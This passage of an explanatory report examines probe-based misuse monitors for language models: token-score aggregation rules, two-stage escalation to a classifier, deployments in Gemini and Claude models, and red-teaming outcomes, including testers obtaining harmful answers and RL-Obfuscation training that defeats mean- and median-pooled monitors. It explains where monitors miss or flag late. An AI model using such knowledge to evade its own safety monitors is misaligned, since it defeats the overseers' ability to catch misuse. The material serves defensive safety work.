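To measure the effect of the rule for combining token scores, the researchers would have to randomly assign attackers to two versions of the system that differ only in that rule and escalate the same share of harmless traffic. High-risk vulnerabilities are too rare for such a trial to be practical. If the true rates were 0.005 and 0.01 per thousand attempts, an ordinary statistical test would need roughly nine million attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the four campaigns together had about 1.7 million. A trial that counted partial successes, such as the number of questions each attack gets answered, would need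 fewer attempts.

So the evidence that smoothing helps this probe still comes from the fixed jailbreaks. The red-teaming shows that a system containing an EMA probe can be very hard to break, but not how the same system would have done with a mean or a maximum.

### What a second stage changes

A second classifier makes sensitive rules more practical, because a false alarm from the probe then leads to some extra computation instead of a refusal. Suppose a monitor uses max pooling on harmless texts of 3,000 tokens whose scores are independent and normally distributed. If every flag led to a refusal, keeping refusals to 0.05% of these texts would require a threshold of about 5.1 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If flagged texts go to a second classifier instead, and the probe may flag 5.5% of them, the threshold can drop to about 4.1. A harmful passage that peaks at 4.5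 would then reach the second classifier, whereas the higher threshold would miss it.

The extra compute used by the flags is easy to estimate. In the third system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which read about 10% of traffic. Together they used 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic. A probe uses almost no compute, so the production system uses about 0.055 times that baseline, nearly all of it on the 5.5% of traffic that it escalates. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

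Nearly all of the compute the safeguard uses is therefore proportional to the number of escalations. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute used to serve Claude Opus 4. An aggregation rule that doubled the share of escalated traffic would raise that to about 2%, which a developer might gladly accept in exchange for fewer misses.

A harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and improving the second classifier cannot raise that above 95%. The researchers therefore set the first threshold in their earlier two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

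Streaming reduces this limit somewhat. The probe keeps scoring as the reply grows, so an exchange that is below the threshold at token 200 can still cross it at token 600. By then, the user may already have received part of a harmful answer.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. The main text of their paper doesn't name the aggregation rule in the deployed probes. The rolling-window attention probe is an obvious candidate because they selected it for further experiments, but they don't present it as the production design.

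The paper also reports no results from live traffic or from people attacking the deployed system. Its evidence for a second stage comes from the test sets, where sending about 8% of texts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though with wide error bars.

### Later Claude deployments

Anthropic extended its probes from weapons to cybersecurity in 2026. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company was using probes to flag potential misuse as Claude generates its responses. Cyber Security News reported that six new cybersecurity probes were released alongside Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledged that blocking traffic based on the probes would cause friction for legitimate security researchers.

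The company avoided that friction in April with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's system card, probes monitored three categories of use: those that are almost never benign, such as developing computer worms; those with some benign uses but serious potential for harm, such as writing exploits; and those that are frequently benign, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The probes did not block anything, because the partners needed the model for defensive work. In that setting, a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, so a developer can use a very sensitive rule. Anthropic doesn't specify which rule it chose in the card's account of these probes.

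Anthropic resumed blocking in June, when it released the same underlying model in two forms, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for general use. Their *System Card* (2026) describes a design modeled on the earlier production system. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious exchanges to a language model classifier, and the final decision combines the results of both. On most interfaces, a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, so the usual result of a false alarm is a weaker answer. The section on cyber safeguards does not specify an aggregation rule. An EMA would fit the description, but it is only a guess that Anthropic uses one.

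The training data for these safeguards emphasized long tasks in which the model uses software tools and a dangerous goal may emerge only gradually. On a test that asks a model to exploit flaws in a web browser's code, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had done a good deal of work before the flag. The delay may have occurred because the first steps looked like ordinary debugging or because the combined score rose slowly, and the published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

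Several groups then tried to break the safeguards:

- In a public bounty, about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort produced two successes on single tasks and no universal jailbreak. These participants attacked Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data.
- A private bounty on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.
- An automated attacker built by Anthropic completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards.
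- The UK AI Security Institute obtained answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one.

The bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, and Anthropic says this limits its confidence in the results. The institute described its findings as interim and warned against using the hours it spent to compare Fable 5 with other models. Still, its quick success with single questions is a reason not to rely on the bounty results alone. Long tasks give the safeguards many more chances to flag something, and an attacker has to avoid being flagged every time.

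A test by the security company 10a Labs bears more directly on aggregation. The company spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of the guarded model and failed. It found that the safeguards responded not only to risky keywords but also to the broader pattern once enough pieces of an operation had appeared together. A system that combines evidence over a long stretch of text should behave this way. But the language model classifier reads the whole exchange and could produce this behavior by itself, whatever rule the probe uses.

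Live systems also change after release, as attackers and defenders keep adapting. When someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the reported behavior, which it regarded as routine defensive work. Anthropic also expanded its probes to cover more warning signs after analyzing 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. A test result therefore describes the safeguards as they were at the time of the test.

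Much of the adjustment is to the threshold. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones, with a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but still more flags than for the less capable Claude Opus 5. Better training data, a different threshold or a different aggregation rule could each have contributed to the improvement.

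### When training changes the model

In these deployments, each probe is specific to one model, so the public bounty needed a separate one for Opus 4.8. Evasion is harder to resist when training directly pressures the model to keep a monitor's score low. The reinforcement-learning study *RL-Obfuscation* (June 2025) reported that such training defeated monitors that used the mean or median over tokens, but not those that used the maximum or attention. This would make sense if some harmful tokens kept their high scores.
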